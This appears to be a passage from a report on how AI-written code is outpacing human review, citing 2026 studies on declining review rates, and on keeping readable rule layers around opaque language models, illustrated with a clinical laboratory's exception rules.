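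### Review capacity

Reviewing rules saves work only if the rules change slowly enough for people to read them. Software development shows what can happen when a machine speeds up the proposals. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

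The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, this gives roughly the following numbers:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human comment | 39 | 65 |
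| Approved by a human or otherwise reviewed, without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated review covered much of what people didn't review, rising from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

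Less human review did not lead to a visible drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and any gradual decline in maintainability. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending, so other firms may see smaller changes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code for AI research. Another person had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of those from the heaviest users of AI agents. For these users, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so their habits explain part of the difference.

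AI-written changes may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no support for the idea that having an AI do the reviewing removes the difficulty of having too much to review. The survey can't establish cause, though, and the interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

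He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. For example, a laboratory could require the biochemist to approve any rule that cancels a call about high potassium, but allow changes to the wording of comments without approval.

### Models without a complete set of rules

A large language model has no complete, readable hypothesis for an expert to inspect. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. An expert can read samples of its output or the instructions people have given it, but she can't predict from either what it will do in every future case. According to Natarajan and colleagues, users of such models mostly give finished text a thumbs up or down, which is closer to monitoring an automated system than to working with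 a partner.

The expert can have firmer control over a readable layer around the model, such as AutoSpec's safety rules or a ripple-down wrapper. With AutoSpec, she can inspect the limits on an agent, but not its reasons for choosing one permitted action over another. With RuleChef, she can read everything that makes the decisions, because the language model takes no part once the rules are running.

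A wrapper can be kept when the model is replaced, but its exceptions may no longer be right. Suppose the old model called about every damaged sample with a high reading, so the biochemist added an exception that cancels those calls. The supplier then installs a better model that calls about a damaged sample only if the patient has kidney failure. Her exception now wrongly cancels these calls. The laboratory should therefore run its stored cases through the new model with and without the old exceptions, and ask her to review any exception that changes a correct answer.
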